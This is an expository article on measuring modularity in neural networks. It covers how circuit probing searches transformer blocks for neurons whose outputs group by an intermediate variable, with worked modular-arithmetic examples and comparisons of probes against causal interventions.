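# Modularity of neural networks: how to measure whether components partition their outputs according to an intermediate variable

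## What does it mean for a component's outputs to be partitioned by a variable?

A system is modular if it breaks down into parts that a person can describe, and to some degree handle, one at a time. Biologists, engineers and computer scientists all use the term, but Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, found no definition that the fields share. Some writers mean that the parts interact little, others that each part has its own function, and others that a part can be reused or replaced. Nobody assigns functions to the parts of an ordinary neural network before training, so researchers have to measure whether it has modules in any of these senses.

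An intermediate variable is a quantity that a network computes from its input on the way to its answer. For example, to choose "are" over "is" in "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", a language model needs the number of the subject, "keys", and has to disregard the singular noun "cabinet", which is closer to the verb. Subject number is therefore a plausible intermediate variable, and we can propose it without knowing the rest of the model's algorithm. If some part of the network computes it, that part's outputs should fall into two groups, one for singular subjects and one for plural. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) built a search method on this expectation in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*.

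Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks arrive at their answers, care about such parts for a practical reason: a separable part can be studied and tested alone. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the work to reverse-engineering a compiled program, and their method is to rewrite a model as a sum of terms that one can reason about independently. Separability also matters to anyone who wants to change a model. Sun and Guyon point out that editing one learned behaviour without damaging the others presupposes that the behaviours come apart in the first place. (Whether a more modular network really is easier for people to interpret is an empirical matter.)

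### Blocks, updates and the tools for examining them

The language models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector: a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model, tens of thousands in a large one. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which passes through a stack of blocks. Attention blocks can bring in information from other positions. MLP blocks (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) work on one position at a time. Every block reads the residual stream, computes a vector of the same length and adds it back. That added vector is the block's update, so at any depth the residual stream r is a plain sum,

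r = e + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ,

where e is the token's initial vector and the u's are the updates so far.

Because the blocks only add their outputs, we can speak of what a single block contributed. The same is true of the heads within an attention block. Elhage and colleagues show that the block is a sum over its heads, which are small units that run in parallel and each add their own output. Below, "component" means any part of a network whose output we can read separately in this way: a block, a head, or a chosen set of neurons or weights.

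In the example, the model predicts the verb at the position of "cabinet", the last token before the verb. The word "cabinet" doesn't show that the subject is plural, so attention has to carry that information from "keys", either directly or through the words between. The natural place to look for subject number is therefore the updates that blocks make at the last token.

Researchers commonly study such updates with probes, binary masks and ablation. A probe is a classifier trained to read a variable's value from a model's internal vectors, while the model itself stays unchanged. A binary mask is a list of zeros and ones that switches individual neurons or weights of a frozen model off or leaves them on. The parts left on form a circuit, which here means a subset of a component that researchers suspect computes one variable. A circuit also produces an update that researchers can read. To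 ablate a component, they replace its contribution with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and measure how the model's answers change.

### Decodable and partitioned

We write x for an input, u(x) for the component's output and z(x) for the value of the variable. Here x is the beginning of a sentence, u(x) is one block's update at the last token, and z(x) is singular or plural.

The variable is *decodable* from the component if the output settles its value. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, express this as mutual information,

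I(z; u) = H(z) − H(z|u),

where H(z) is the uncertainty about the variable, in bits, and H(z|u) is the uncertainty left over once the output is known. Decodable means that H(z|u) is near zero. If half the sentences have plural subjects, H(z) is one bit and the component supplies all of it. A probe gives only a lower bound on this quantity, since a weak probe can miss information that is there.

Decodability is a very weak requirement. Pimentel and colleagues prove that if a model gives every sentence its own distinct set of vectors, those vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. We should expect the vectors to be distinct, because there are only countably many sentences and a continuum of possible vectors. By this standard, a component that merely copied its input would pass for every variable that can be computed from the input. A probe of limited power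 also gives some indication of how easily the variable can be extracted. Pimentel and colleagues thought ease of extraction was important but left it to others to define precisely.

To say that outputs are *partitioned* by the variable is to ask for more. The output has to settle z, and in addition it has to vary little once z is fixed. Let μ be the average output over all inputs and μ_z the average over inputs that share one value of z. The total spread of the outputs then splits in two:

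average of ‖u − μ‖² = average of ‖μ_z − μ‖² + average of ‖u − μ_z‖².

The first term on the right is the spread between groups and the second is the spread within them. Xu and Liu (2023) state the identity for covariance matrices in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, a study of image classifiers whose outputs gather around one point per class. A component partitions its outputs by z to the extent that the within-group term is a small share of the total and the group averages are far apart. The second condition is needed because a variable with fifty values could have a tiny within-group share even if two of its groups coincided. Lepori and colleagues compare the directions of updates by cosine and ignore their lengths. This changes the definition little, because the squared distance between vectors of length one equals 2(1 − cosine).

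Whether a variable partitions the outputs depends on the distances between them, so a variable can be decodable from outputs that it does not partition. Suppose an update has two entries. The first is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and the second is a number between −0.1 and 0.1 that depends on the noun. If the nouns are spread evenly over that range, the within-group share is about 0.3%. If we then multiply the second entry by 100, a probe can read the first entry exactly as before, but the within-group share rises to about 97%, and "the keys" lies closer to "the key" than to most other plural subjects. Xu and Liu point out that no invertible linear transformation changes how well the best linear probe does, but many of them change distances and cosines. They consider this a drawback of distance measures because they want to predict how well a linear classifier will do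 on new tasks. Here, because a partition depends on distance, finding one gives us information that a probe cannot, but failing to find one is poor evidence that the information is missing.

Both properties also depend on the set of inputs. If every test sentence had a subject and a nearby noun of the same number ("the keys to the cabinets", "the key to the cabinet"), a component that tracked the nearest noun's number would partition its outputs perfectly by subject number.

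### The case of 2 and 111

Arithmetic modulo 113, which keeps only the remainder after division by 113, shows the difference between decodable and partitioned more clearly. The squares of 2 and 111 are both 4, because 111² = 12,321 = 109 × 113 + 4. Every square except 0 has exactly two square roots, a and 113 − a, so the 113 possible inputs have 57 distinct squares.

Suppose a component stores only which number it received. Its output is a list of 113 entries, all zero except for a one at the input's position. A linear probe can read the square modulo 113 from this output without error. For the square 4 it checks entries 2 and 111, and likewise for the others. But the outputs for 2 and 111 have a cosine similarity of zero, just like the outputs for 2 and 3, so the probe, not the component, groups the inputs that share a square. A component that had computed the square and passed on nothing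 else would send 2 and 111 to the same vector.

The first component's output carries 6.82 bits, of which the square accounts for 5.83. The remaining 0.99 bits distinguish paired inputs such as 2 and 111 (the figure is slightly below one bit because 0 has no partner). Half of the total spread in the first component's outputs lies within groups, compared with none for the second. Completely unrelated outputs also give one half whenever the groups are pairs, so this result doesn't indicate partial grouping. With m inputs per value, unrelated outputs give roughly 1 − 1/m, which is close to one for subject number, where thousands of sentences share each value.

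Something like the first component occurs in practice. Lepori and colleagues trained a small transformer to compute a² + b modulo 113, which requires computing a² but not b². Linear and nonlinear probes still decoded b² from the trained model with 100% accuracy, because b determines b².

### Used

A variable is *used* if the model's answer depends on the component's output through that variable. In the running example, one could replace a block's update for "the keys to the cabinet" with its update for "the key to the cabinet". If the model uses the subject number in that update, its preference should move from "are" towards "is". Substituting an update from another sentence with a plural subject should leave the preference unchanged.

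Decodability is necessary for this but far from sufficient, as Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*. They call an encoding functional if the model relies on it, and spurious if a probe can exploit it but the model does not rely on it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that the probe and the model are separate, so a probe's good performance does not guarantee that the property plays any part in the model's predictions. The information might be left over from earlier processing and unused by any later block, a possibility that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions. For example, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) studied subject number in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. They broke down the internal vectors of the small language model Pythia-70M into simpler features, and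 found more features that mark a noun as plural than features that change the verb when altered. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats a successful probe as a source of hypotheses, which still need an intervention to confirm them.

A component could sort its outputs perfectly by subject number even if no later block reads them. Later blocks can also use a variable that does not partition the component's outputs. Xu and Liu prove that if a classifier's last-layer features have more dimensions than there are classes, one can add any amount of within-class variation to them without changing the loss, because the variation can go in directions that the final readout ignores. They saw something similar when they trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs. Variation within classes shrank along the directions that separate the class averages and grew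 in the remaining directions. So a whole attention block may well supply the subject number that decides the verb while its update also varies with the noun, the topic and other things. This is a good reason to use a mask to look inside the block for a subset of neurons whose joint output is partitioned even though the block's output is not.

### Three questions under one word

This section is about whether one component groups its outputs by one variable. People often mean something else when they call a network modular, and a network can be modular in one sense but not the other.

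Modularity may mean that different variables have different components. A network could compute subject number and verb tense in separate places, or in one place that serves both. Finding that a component's outputs are well partitioned by a variable does not show which is the case. Lepori and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a² − b² modulo 113 and found circuits for a² and for −b² within the same attention block, so the two variables were not separated at the level of blocks. The usual standard of evidence for separation is a double dissociation, in which removing part A harms task A and spares task B, and removing part B does the opposite. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) adopt this standard from neuroscience in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. Networks that meet it have functional modularity. This does not require specialised neurons, since two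 functions can occupy separate directions in the space of activations while every neuron contributes to both. Structural modularity is a different property that describes a network's wiring, with dense connections inside groups and sparse connections between them.

Or they may mean that different values of one variable have different components, such as one set of neurons for plural subjects and another for singular ones. A perfect partition doesn't establish this, because a single set of neurons could separate the two groups perfectly by adding a vector d for plural subjects and −d for singular ones. Sun and Guyon cite work on image classifiers, where the values are the classes, that used masks to find the parameters responsible for individual classes. For grammatical number, Solinsky and Pakhomov could push Pythia-70M towards singular verbs by removing the plural features from a subject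 noun, but the corresponding singular features gave them much less control over the verb. They suggest that the model marks plural and represents singular as the absence of that mark, in which case only plural would have its own component.

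## How does circuit probing look for such a component?

Circuit probing searches one block of a trained transformer for neurons whose joint output falls into groups according to a variable the researcher specifies in advance. Lepori et al. (revised February 2025) look inside the block because they expect its full update to mix that variable with other things.

Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, saw this kind of mixing develop in an image classifier. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured how well each layer in the network's last block separated the classes. Separation improved in every layer early in training, but later worsened in all layers except the last. They attribute the later mixing to features that several classes share.

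### Choosing neurons in a frozen block

The researcher first labels N inputs with the value of the variable, for example singular or plural. The labels define an N × N table, with a one for each pair of inputs that share a value and a zero for every other pair. If a component's outputs are similar for the pairs marked one and dissimilar for the rest, Lepori and colleagues conclude that the component computes the variable or something isomorphic to it. They include isomorphic variables because the table records only which inputs share a value, not what that value is. For example, b² and −b² modulo 113 produce the same table, so circuit probing cannot distinguish them.

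The researcher next chooses a block and a token position, usually the last token, where the model makes its prediction. The researcher then freezes all the model's weights and attaches a mask to the block's neurons. A "neuron" here is a column of one of the block's weight matrices, containing the weights that together produce one number. All the weights in a column share one mask value, so the search keeps or drops them together.

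Lepori and colleagues use GPT-2, a language model design that OpenAI published in 2019. Its attention blocks have two such matrices. One computes the queries, keys and values, which determine where each head takes information from and what information it takes. The other turns the heads' results into the block's update. In the study's smallest models, whose vectors have 128 entries, the two matrices together have 384 + 128 = 512 neurons, which gives 2⁵¹² (about 10¹⁵⁴) possible circuits.

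Dropping a column of the output matrix removes the input's influence on one entry of the update. Dropping a query or key column acts less directly, by changing the attention weights, so the head may read from different positions. A circuit's update therefore isn't always just some of the entries of the full update, and the circuit's update and the remaining neurons' update may not add up to the original. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how several circuits in one block combine into a single update.

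*NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023) is a Python library that trains masks of this kind over the weights or neurons of GPT-2, BERT and some image models. Its documentation also covers subnetwork probing, an earlier method by Cao and colleagues that trains a mask and a linear probe together. The probe can do some of the sorting in that method, whereas circuit probing trains only the mask, so the grouping has to appear in the masked block's own outputs.

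### Scoring the masked outputs

To train the mask we need a number that falls as the outputs become better grouped. Lepori and colleagues use the soft nearest neighbour loss. Imagine that for each input in a batch we draw one of the other inputs at random, with a higher chance for inputs whose outputs are closer. The loss is low if the input we draw usually has the same value of the variable. In the form that Frosst and colleagues give, with u for an output, z for the value of the variable and b for the number of inputs in the batch,

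shareᵢ = Σ exp(−‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖²/T) over the j with zⱼ = zᵢ, divided by Σ exp(−‖uᵢ − uₖ‖²/T) over all k,

loss = −(1/b) Σᵢ log shareᵢ,

where neither sum includes the input i itself. The share is the probability of drawing an input with the same value. The temperature T sets how quickly that probability falls off with distance. At a low temperature only the closest outputs matter.

Lepori and colleagues replace the squared distance with cosine similarity. For vectors u and v of length one, the squared distance is 2(1 − cosine), so at T = 2 the term exp(−‖u − v‖²/T) equals exp(cosine) times a constant, which cancels in the fraction. The cosine version at temperature 1 is therefore the standard loss at temperature 2, applied to outputs scaled to length one.

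Suppose a block has only two neurons that matter at the last token. One, the number neuron, outputs +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The other, the type neuron, outputs +1 if the noun names a person and −1 if it names a thing. The block's outputs for four subjects are then: "farmers" (1, 1), "keys" (1, −1), "farmer" (−1, 1) and "key" (−1, −1).

Take "farmers". Its cosine similarity is 0 with "keys", 0 with "farmer" and −1 with "key". Only "keys" has the same number, so the share is

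e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁰ + e⁻¹) = 1/2.37 ≈ 0.42.

The other three subjects give the same result by symmetry, so the loss is −log 0.42 ≈ 0.86. If the mask removes the type neuron, "farmers" and "keys" become (1, 0), while "farmer" and "key" become (−1, 0). The share rises to e/(e + 2e⁻¹) ≈ 0.79, and the loss falls to 0.24. Removing the number neuron instead would raise the loss to 2.24, because "farmers" would then coincide with "farmer" and point in the opposite direction from "keys".

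| Neurons kept | Share with the same number | Loss | Share if the exponent is a distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Number only | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Type only | 0.11 | 2.24 | 0.47 |

The last column is there because the equation that Lepori and colleagues print differs from the standard one. It has no logarithm, and its exponent is "cosine_dist", a distance, where the method needs a similarity. If that distance is 1 − cosine, the share goes up when outputs with the same value move apart, so a search that maximised it would keep the type neuron and discard the number neuron. The distance is most likely a notation error, because the paper's text describes a loss that brings inputs of the same class together, and a search that pushed them apart could hardly have produced the high scores reported below.

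The same argument can't explain the missing logarithm, since maximising the average share would also group the outputs. But the logarithm makes a large practical difference when a variable has many values. For example, if the variable is a² modulo 113 and the batch has 500 inputs, the size that Lepori and colleagues used, each input has the same square as about nine others. If all outputs were identical, the share would be 1.8%. If the 57 squares formed 57 tight groups as far apart as possible, it would be only about 4.7%, because exp(cosine) never exceeds 2.72 and the other 490 inputs dominate the sum. A perfect partition therefore improves the objective by only 0.03 without the logarithm, whereas with it the loss falls from about 4.03 to 3.05. The method also penalises circuit size, and without the logarithm that penalty would be about thirty times larger relative to the gain from grouping.

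By the same arithmetic, raw losses are not comparable across variables. A loss of 3.05 is nearly perfect for a square modulo 113 but terrible for subject number.

### From half-open gates to a binary mask

Gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, makes many small adjustments, and a mask of zeros and ones does not allow small adjustments. Lepori and colleagues get around this with a technique that Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, devised for shrinking networks. Each neuron gets an adjustable number s, and the mask value is

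m = σ(βs), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

This function, the sigmoid, rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so m acts as a gate that can be partly open. The factor β controls how sharp the transition is. As β grows, m approaches 1 for every positive s and 0 for every negative s.

Training lasts 90 epochs (passes through the data). All the s values start at 0, which leaves every gate half open. β rises exponentially to 200. On the schedule Savarese and colleagues describe, it starts at 1 and reaches about 14 halfway through. A neuron with s = 0.05 has a gate of 0.51 at β = 1, 0.67 at β = 14 and 0.99995 at β = 200. With s = −0.05, the gate falls to 0.00005 at β = 200. At the end, a step function replaces the sigmoid, so each neuron is either fully included or fully excluded.

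In the example with "farmers" and "keys", half-open gates halve both entries of every output. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the loss starts at 0.86, the same as without a mask. Gradient descent then opens the number gate and closes the type gate. When the gates reach 0.6 and 0.4, the loss is down to 0.54. If β were high from the beginning, a few early steps would push the gates to 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is almost flat and later steps could hardly move them back.

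An extra term, λ times the sum of the mask values, penalizes larger circuits more. For a mask of zeros and ones, this sum is the number of entries kept, called the L0 norm. Lepori and colleagues set λ to 10⁻⁶ for one-layer models, 10⁻⁷ for GPT-2 Small and 10⁻⁸ for GPT-2 Medium, since larger blocks have more entries.

Savarese and colleagues trained the weights together with the mask because they wanted small networks that perform well. Lepori and colleagues keep the weights frozen because they want to know what the model has already learned. Freezing the weights does not fully show this, because selecting weights is itself a kind of training. Training masks on random networks helps measure how much selection alone can do.

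### One reference vector for each value

With the mask fixed, the researcher tests the circuit on inputs not used to train the mask. For each value of the variable, the researcher picks a random training input with that value and uses the circuit's output for it as the reference vector. The researcher then labels each held-out input with the value whose reference vector is nearest to the circuit's output for that input. The partition score is the percentage of correct labels.

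Using only one reference output per value makes the test strict. Frosst and colleagues point out that their loss can be low even if a class forms several tight clusters far from one another. For example, a circuit might send half the singular subjects to (1, 0) and half to (−1, 0), and half the plural subjects to (0, 1) and half to (0, −1). A classifier that compared each output with many training outputs would label every subject correctly. But if the only references are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the singular subjects at (−1, 0) are closer to the plural reference, and the plural subjects at (0, −1) are closer to the singular one. The score is then 50%, no better than guessing. A high partition score therefore means that the outputs for each value form roughly one cluster, separate from those for other values.

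For variables like a² modulo 113, Lepori and colleagues treat 50% as the chance level, although blind guessing among the 57 squares would be right only about 2% of the time. They use the higher baseline because a circuit that merely stored a would label about half of all inputs correctly without grouping any two numbers by their square. For example, 2 and 111 both have the square 4, but such a circuit's outputs for them would be unrelated. If the reference for 4 came from an input with a = 2, every held-out input with a = 2 would match it, and inputs with a = 111 would match nothing in particular. Only a score well above 50% is evidence of grouping.

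Finally, the researcher inverts the mask, setting the circuit's neurons to zero and keeping the rest of the block, then measures how often the model still answers correctly.

### Squares or factors

The first experiment uses a task with two natural solutions. Lepori and colleagues trained a one-layer GPT-2 model, with four attention heads and one MLP block, to compute a² − b² modulo 113. The input is a, b and a token that stands for the modulus, and the model predicts the answer at that last token. They trained the model on 60% of the 113² = 12,769 possible inputs, and it got all of the rest right.

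The model could have learned to compute a² − b² by squaring both numbers and subtracting, or by using the identity a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b). Both methods give the same answer for every input, so accuracy can't distinguish them, but they use different intermediate variables. Lepori and colleagues ran circuit probing for a², −b², a + b and a − b, all modulo 113. They also trained a linear and a nonlinear probe on each variable. The table gives the results for the attention block.

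| Variable | Partition score | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Parameters in circuit | Model accuracy after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² | 99% | 100% | 100% | 53.3% | 0.8% |
| −b² | 99% | 100% | 100% | 53.5% | 0.9% |
| a + b | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| a − b | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 100% |

The scores of 99% are far above the 50% that a circuit could get by passing on a or b alone. To reach 99%, the circuit for a² must produce nearly the same output for 2 and 111, and for almost every other pair of roots, while keeping the groups apart whatever the value of b. This shows only that the circuit groups each number with its negative, not that its outputs represent the squares as quantities that a later block could subtract. All the methods did worse on both squares in the MLP block, so Lepori and colleagues place the computation in the attention block.

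The search returned an empty circuit for both a + b and a − b. If no choice of neurons gives similar outputs for inputs with the same sum, only the size penalty can still be reduced, and it is lowest when the circuit is empty. An empty circuit has the same output for every input, so the classifier's accuracy is at chance, about 1% with 113 possible values. Lepori and colleagues consider this a useful feature of the penalty, because a failed search doesn't return a large, meaningless circuit.

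A failed search is still weak evidence of absence. Lepori and colleagues caution that circuit probing can support the claim that a model performs a computation but can't yet rule one out. The model might spread a + b over neurons that also carry other information, so that no selection of whole neurons would isolate it. The probes can't rule this out either, because a nonlinear probe that received a and b intact would still have to learn addition modulo 113 itself before it could output the sum. If it failed to learn this, the result would look just like the one in the table.

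The transfer test examines the model's behaviour and needs no mask. Lepori and colleagues trained the model further on a² modulo 113 and, separately, on a + b modulo 113. For comparison, they trained models with random initial weights on the same two tasks. If the original model already represents a², it should learn that task faster than a model starting from random weights. If it doesn't use a + b, its existing weights should help little with that task and may even slow learning. The original model learned a² faster than the randomly initialised one and learned a + b more slowly.

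The opposite directions matter because a general advantage of pretrained weights, such as a ready-made mechanism for reading a and b, would have helped with both tasks, and a general disadvantage would have hurt both. I would find the test more convincing if a third model, known to multiply (a + b) by (a − b), showed the reverse pattern. Even so, the transfer test, the probes, the partition scores and a causal method that swaps the values of variables inside the model all support subtraction of squares.

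### Circuits of half a block

Lepori and colleagues describe a successful result of their method as a sparse circuit, but a circuit that keeps 53% of the parameters is barely sparse.

The small penalty helps explain the circuit's size. The two matrices of the attention block contain 128 × 384 + 128 × 128 = 65,536 weights. Even if the penalty counts each weight separately, keeping the entire block adds less than 0.07 to the objective, while a good partition by a² improves it by about 1. The penalty can therefore remove neurons that make no difference to the grouping, but it does little to remove neurons that help slightly or are redundant. The 53% is the size at which one search stopped with one value of λ, and the smallest circuit that partitions by a² could be much smaller. Raising λ step by step and recording the size at which the partition score collapses would test this.

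If 53.3% and 53.5% are shares of the same block, the circuits for a² and −b² must have at least 6.8% of the block in common. Removing the whole circuit for a² would then also remove part of the circuit for −b².

Removing either circuit reduced accuracy from 100% to below 1%, while random guessing among 113 answers would give 0.9%. This is weaker evidence that the model uses the circuits than it first appears, because the model has only one attention block, and a and b can reach the final token only through that block. Deleting about half of it might ruin the answers whichever half was chosen. Accuracy stayed intact for a + b and a − b, but these cases don't provide a useful contrast because the ablation removed nothing in them.

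We would want a random control that applies the same ablation to a random set of neurons of equal size. Lepori and colleagues describe one only for their later experiments on language. They drew five random sets from the neurons outside the circuit, each matching the circuit's number of parameters in every weight matrix. This control is impossible in the arithmetic model, because the circuit contains 53.3% of the parameters and leaves only 46.7% to draw from.

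One could instead draw the random set from the whole block, but a set of that size would contain, on average, about 53% of the circuit. If removing it also ruined the model, we wouldn't know whether the cause was losing part of the circuit or losing half the block. A fairer comparison would remove small sets of equal size, say a tenth of the block, once from inside the circuit and once from outside it. If the model lost far more accuracy in the first case, that would be some evidence that the circuit matters more than the rest of the block. Without that comparison, the ablation adds little to the case for a² and −b², and the transfer test and the swapping of variables provide more of the causal evidence.

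### The same loss on a linear probe

The partition scores could partly reflect the loss as well as the model, because a loss designed to pull inputs with the same label together might succeed on almost any vectors. Lepori and colleagues checked this with a contrastive linear probe. They left the block intact and used the soft nearest neighbour loss to train a linear map from the model's internal vectors to new vectors with 113 entries, a size chosen to give the map as many parameters as their ordinary linear probes. They then ran the same test, with one reference vector per value.

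The new probe's accuracy was low in all three arithmetic experiments. For a² − b², and for a second model trained on two related tasks, it still scored higher on the variables that the model needs than on the others. For a² + b, there was no such difference. Lepori and colleagues conclude that a different training objective can't by itself explain the success of circuit probing.

I think that conclusion is right, but the failure is surprising. Selecting entries of the update is a simple linear map, and a general linear map can also rotate the vectors or add entries together. The ordinary linear probe had recovered a² and −b² with 100% accuracy, so a linear method could extract the information. Perhaps a suitable map existed but training did not find it. Or perhaps the mask succeeds because it acts earlier. Removing query and key neurons can change where the heads attend, and so produce a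 well-grouped update that the intact block never produces.

These explanations have different implications for modularity, and restricting the mask to the output matrix could help distinguish them. The mask could then select entries of the existing update but could not alter attention, so a partition score near 99% would mean that the block's normal output already contains the grouping.

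## Does a clean partition show that the model computes the variable?

A high partition score is better evidence that a model computes a variable than high probe accuracy is. It is not proof, because the search chooses neurons based on the labels and may assemble a grouping that the intact model never uses. The strength of this evidence depends on how high the same search scores when there is nothing to find.

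### A network that learns to square

The model trained on a² + b modulo 113 gives the clearest comparison of the two measures. Lepori and colleagues trained this one-layer transformer on only a third of the 12,769 possible inputs, which leads to grokking, where a model memorises its training examples first and learns to answer new ones much later. Its accuracy on unseen inputs rose slowly for 10,000 epochs, then climbed quickly and was nearly perfect by epoch 17,500.

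They tested for a² in the attention block throughout training. The linear and nonlinear probes scored perfectly very early, while the model was still memorising. The partition score rose gradually and passed 90% before epoch 10,000. Judging by the probes alone, the model had a² thousands of epochs before it could use it. The partition scores suggest, more plausibly, that the block slowly learned to treat a and 113 − a alike, and that the jump in the model's accuracy followed. Nanda and colleagues had found the same order of events in a similar network, but had to reverse-engineer its whole algorithm first.

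The timing also shows that a clean partition doesn't guarantee correct answers. At epoch 10,000 the block already sorted its outputs by a², but the model was still far from reliable on new inputs. Perhaps the step that adds b developed later, or memorised answers still overrode the computed ones.

For b², which the task never requires, the partition score was 54.9%, while the probes scored 100%. Both figures hardly changed during training. The partition score is close to the 51% expected from a circuit that merely stores b. The reference vectors cover 57 of the 113 numbers, and the other 56 would get the right label about once in 57 tries, so about 58 of the 113 labels would be correct.

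The observed 54.9% is 62 of the 113 numbers. On this reading, about five numbers landed next to their partners, where we would expect one by chance. A search that rewards merging partners could easily merge a few of them, and the other 51 numbers stayed apart from theirs. The probe results and the partition score are compatible, since b² can be decoded from the block's output but does not partition it.

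The choice of vector doesn't explain the gap between probing and circuit probing. The probes read the residual stream after the block, whereas circuit probing reads the block's own update, but Lepori and colleagues got nearly the same results when they repeated the probing on the updates.

### Why probes find too much

A linear probe can look up the square of any number that the model's vector identifies. A vector of 128 entries has room for 113 linearly independent directions, one for each number, and a linear map can attach any label to each direction. This guarantee is not exact when a and b share a vector, but the scores of 100% suggest that little was lost. The same probe could probably learn a random label for each number just as well as its square.

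Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to test this suspicion. They trained probes on ELmo, a 2018 language model, to tag each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe has to memorise the tag for each word. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

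A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so it gained 0.1 points in accuracy on the real tags but lost more than 21 points in selectivity, the gap between the two scores. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units kept accuracy on the real tags at 97.2% and cut accuracy on the random tags to 80.6%. Dropout, the most common way to restrain such probes, didn't reliably help. Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about the model. Probes on the first layer of ELMo tagged slightly better than probes on the second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but probes on the second layer were more selective by 5.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make it easier to identify the word.

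A year later, Voita and Titov proposed counting the bits needed to transmit a probe's parameters. A probe that relies on a long lookup table needs many bits, even if its accuracy is high.

Control tasks also have a weakness, which is that they assume a model's vectors can't contain random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe got 74.48% of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This difference, its selectivity, was the lowest of the probes compared, but another test in the paper gave the opposite ranking. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption about random labels. A random tag is still a function of the word, and the vectors do identify the word.

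So a control should preserve any shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the answer. Early states recover it more often than late ones, so a probe could succeed by detecting a state's position. One control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes outscore this control by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

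In the squaring experiment the shortcut is the identity of the number, and the 50% baseline accounts for it.

### Two recent tests of what probes find

Two studies from 2026 compared probe results with interventions on the model.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the model must output ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B. With N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, for example, 255/16 is about 15.94, which rounds down to 15, and 15 mod 16 is 15. A model that followed the formula step by step would raise B to the power D, divide N by the result, round down and take the remainder mod B. Three models with different random seeds averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B absent from training.

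At the token that holds D, linear probes explained all of the variance in B^D and 96% of the variance in the quotient N/B^D, both quantities in the formula. A regression on the raw values of N, B and D explained only 25% and 50%, so these quantities were much easier to read from the model's vectors than from the input. These results are weaker evidence that the model follows the formula than they appear, because untrained networks with the same architecture also yielded much of this information, in some cases nearly as much as the trained ones.

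Darade and Thorat then tested what the token for D passes on to the positions that produce the answer, which read from it through attention. At every layer, the experimenters replaced what those positions read from this token with what they would have read for a second input, the donor. If the token passed on B^D or the quotient, a donor with a different base should change the answer. However, the models always gave their original answer when the donor had a different base or a different N. When the donor differed only in D, the models switched to the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases.

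The token for D therefore holds B^D and the quotient, but the output positions use only D from it. The timing of the dependence fits this. Blocking the route in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, while blocking it in layers 1 to 9 reduced accuracy to 35.06%, although the quotient was easiest to read from the token at layer 2. A separate search for the attention connections that matter found that N, B and D travel to the output positions mostly by separate routes and combine there. About a fifth of the candidate connections were enough for 93.4% accuracy. Darade and Thorat refuted the natural inference from the probes, that the model computes the quotient at D's token and sends it on. The model may still form a quotient at the output positions, because they did not fully work out how those positions combine the three inputs.

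A partition score would have the same problem. A mask over a block at D's token might find neurons whose outputs group cleanly by B^D, even though the output positions use only D from that token.

van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, approached the matter from the other end, beginning with components that interventions had already identified as important. They studied a transformer for symbolic regression, which receives a set of data points and writes a formula that fits them. For each of eight operations, such as sine and logarithm, they searched for a circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks that was enough to make the model write that operation. They then trained probes on ten components inside each circuit and ten outside it, to predict whether the formula contained the operation.

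The sine circuit is the best example. When only this circuit was active, the model always had sine among its top three predictions, and when only the rest of the model was active, it never did. Yet the probes scored 94% on components inside the circuit and 93% on those outside. Over all operations and search settings, average accuracy outside the circuits ranged from 88% to 98%. Two of the 28 comparisons showed a significant difference, both for the logarithm, but with a threshold of 5% we would expect one or two by chance.

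Some circuits in the study support this conclusion better than others. Only 13 of the 28 met all of van Breda and Acar's criteria, and the circuits contained 40% to 78% of the model's components, so some components outside them may also have mattered. The sine result doesn't have this problem, because the components outside that circuit could not produce a sine, even together.

### Can the mask build what it finds?

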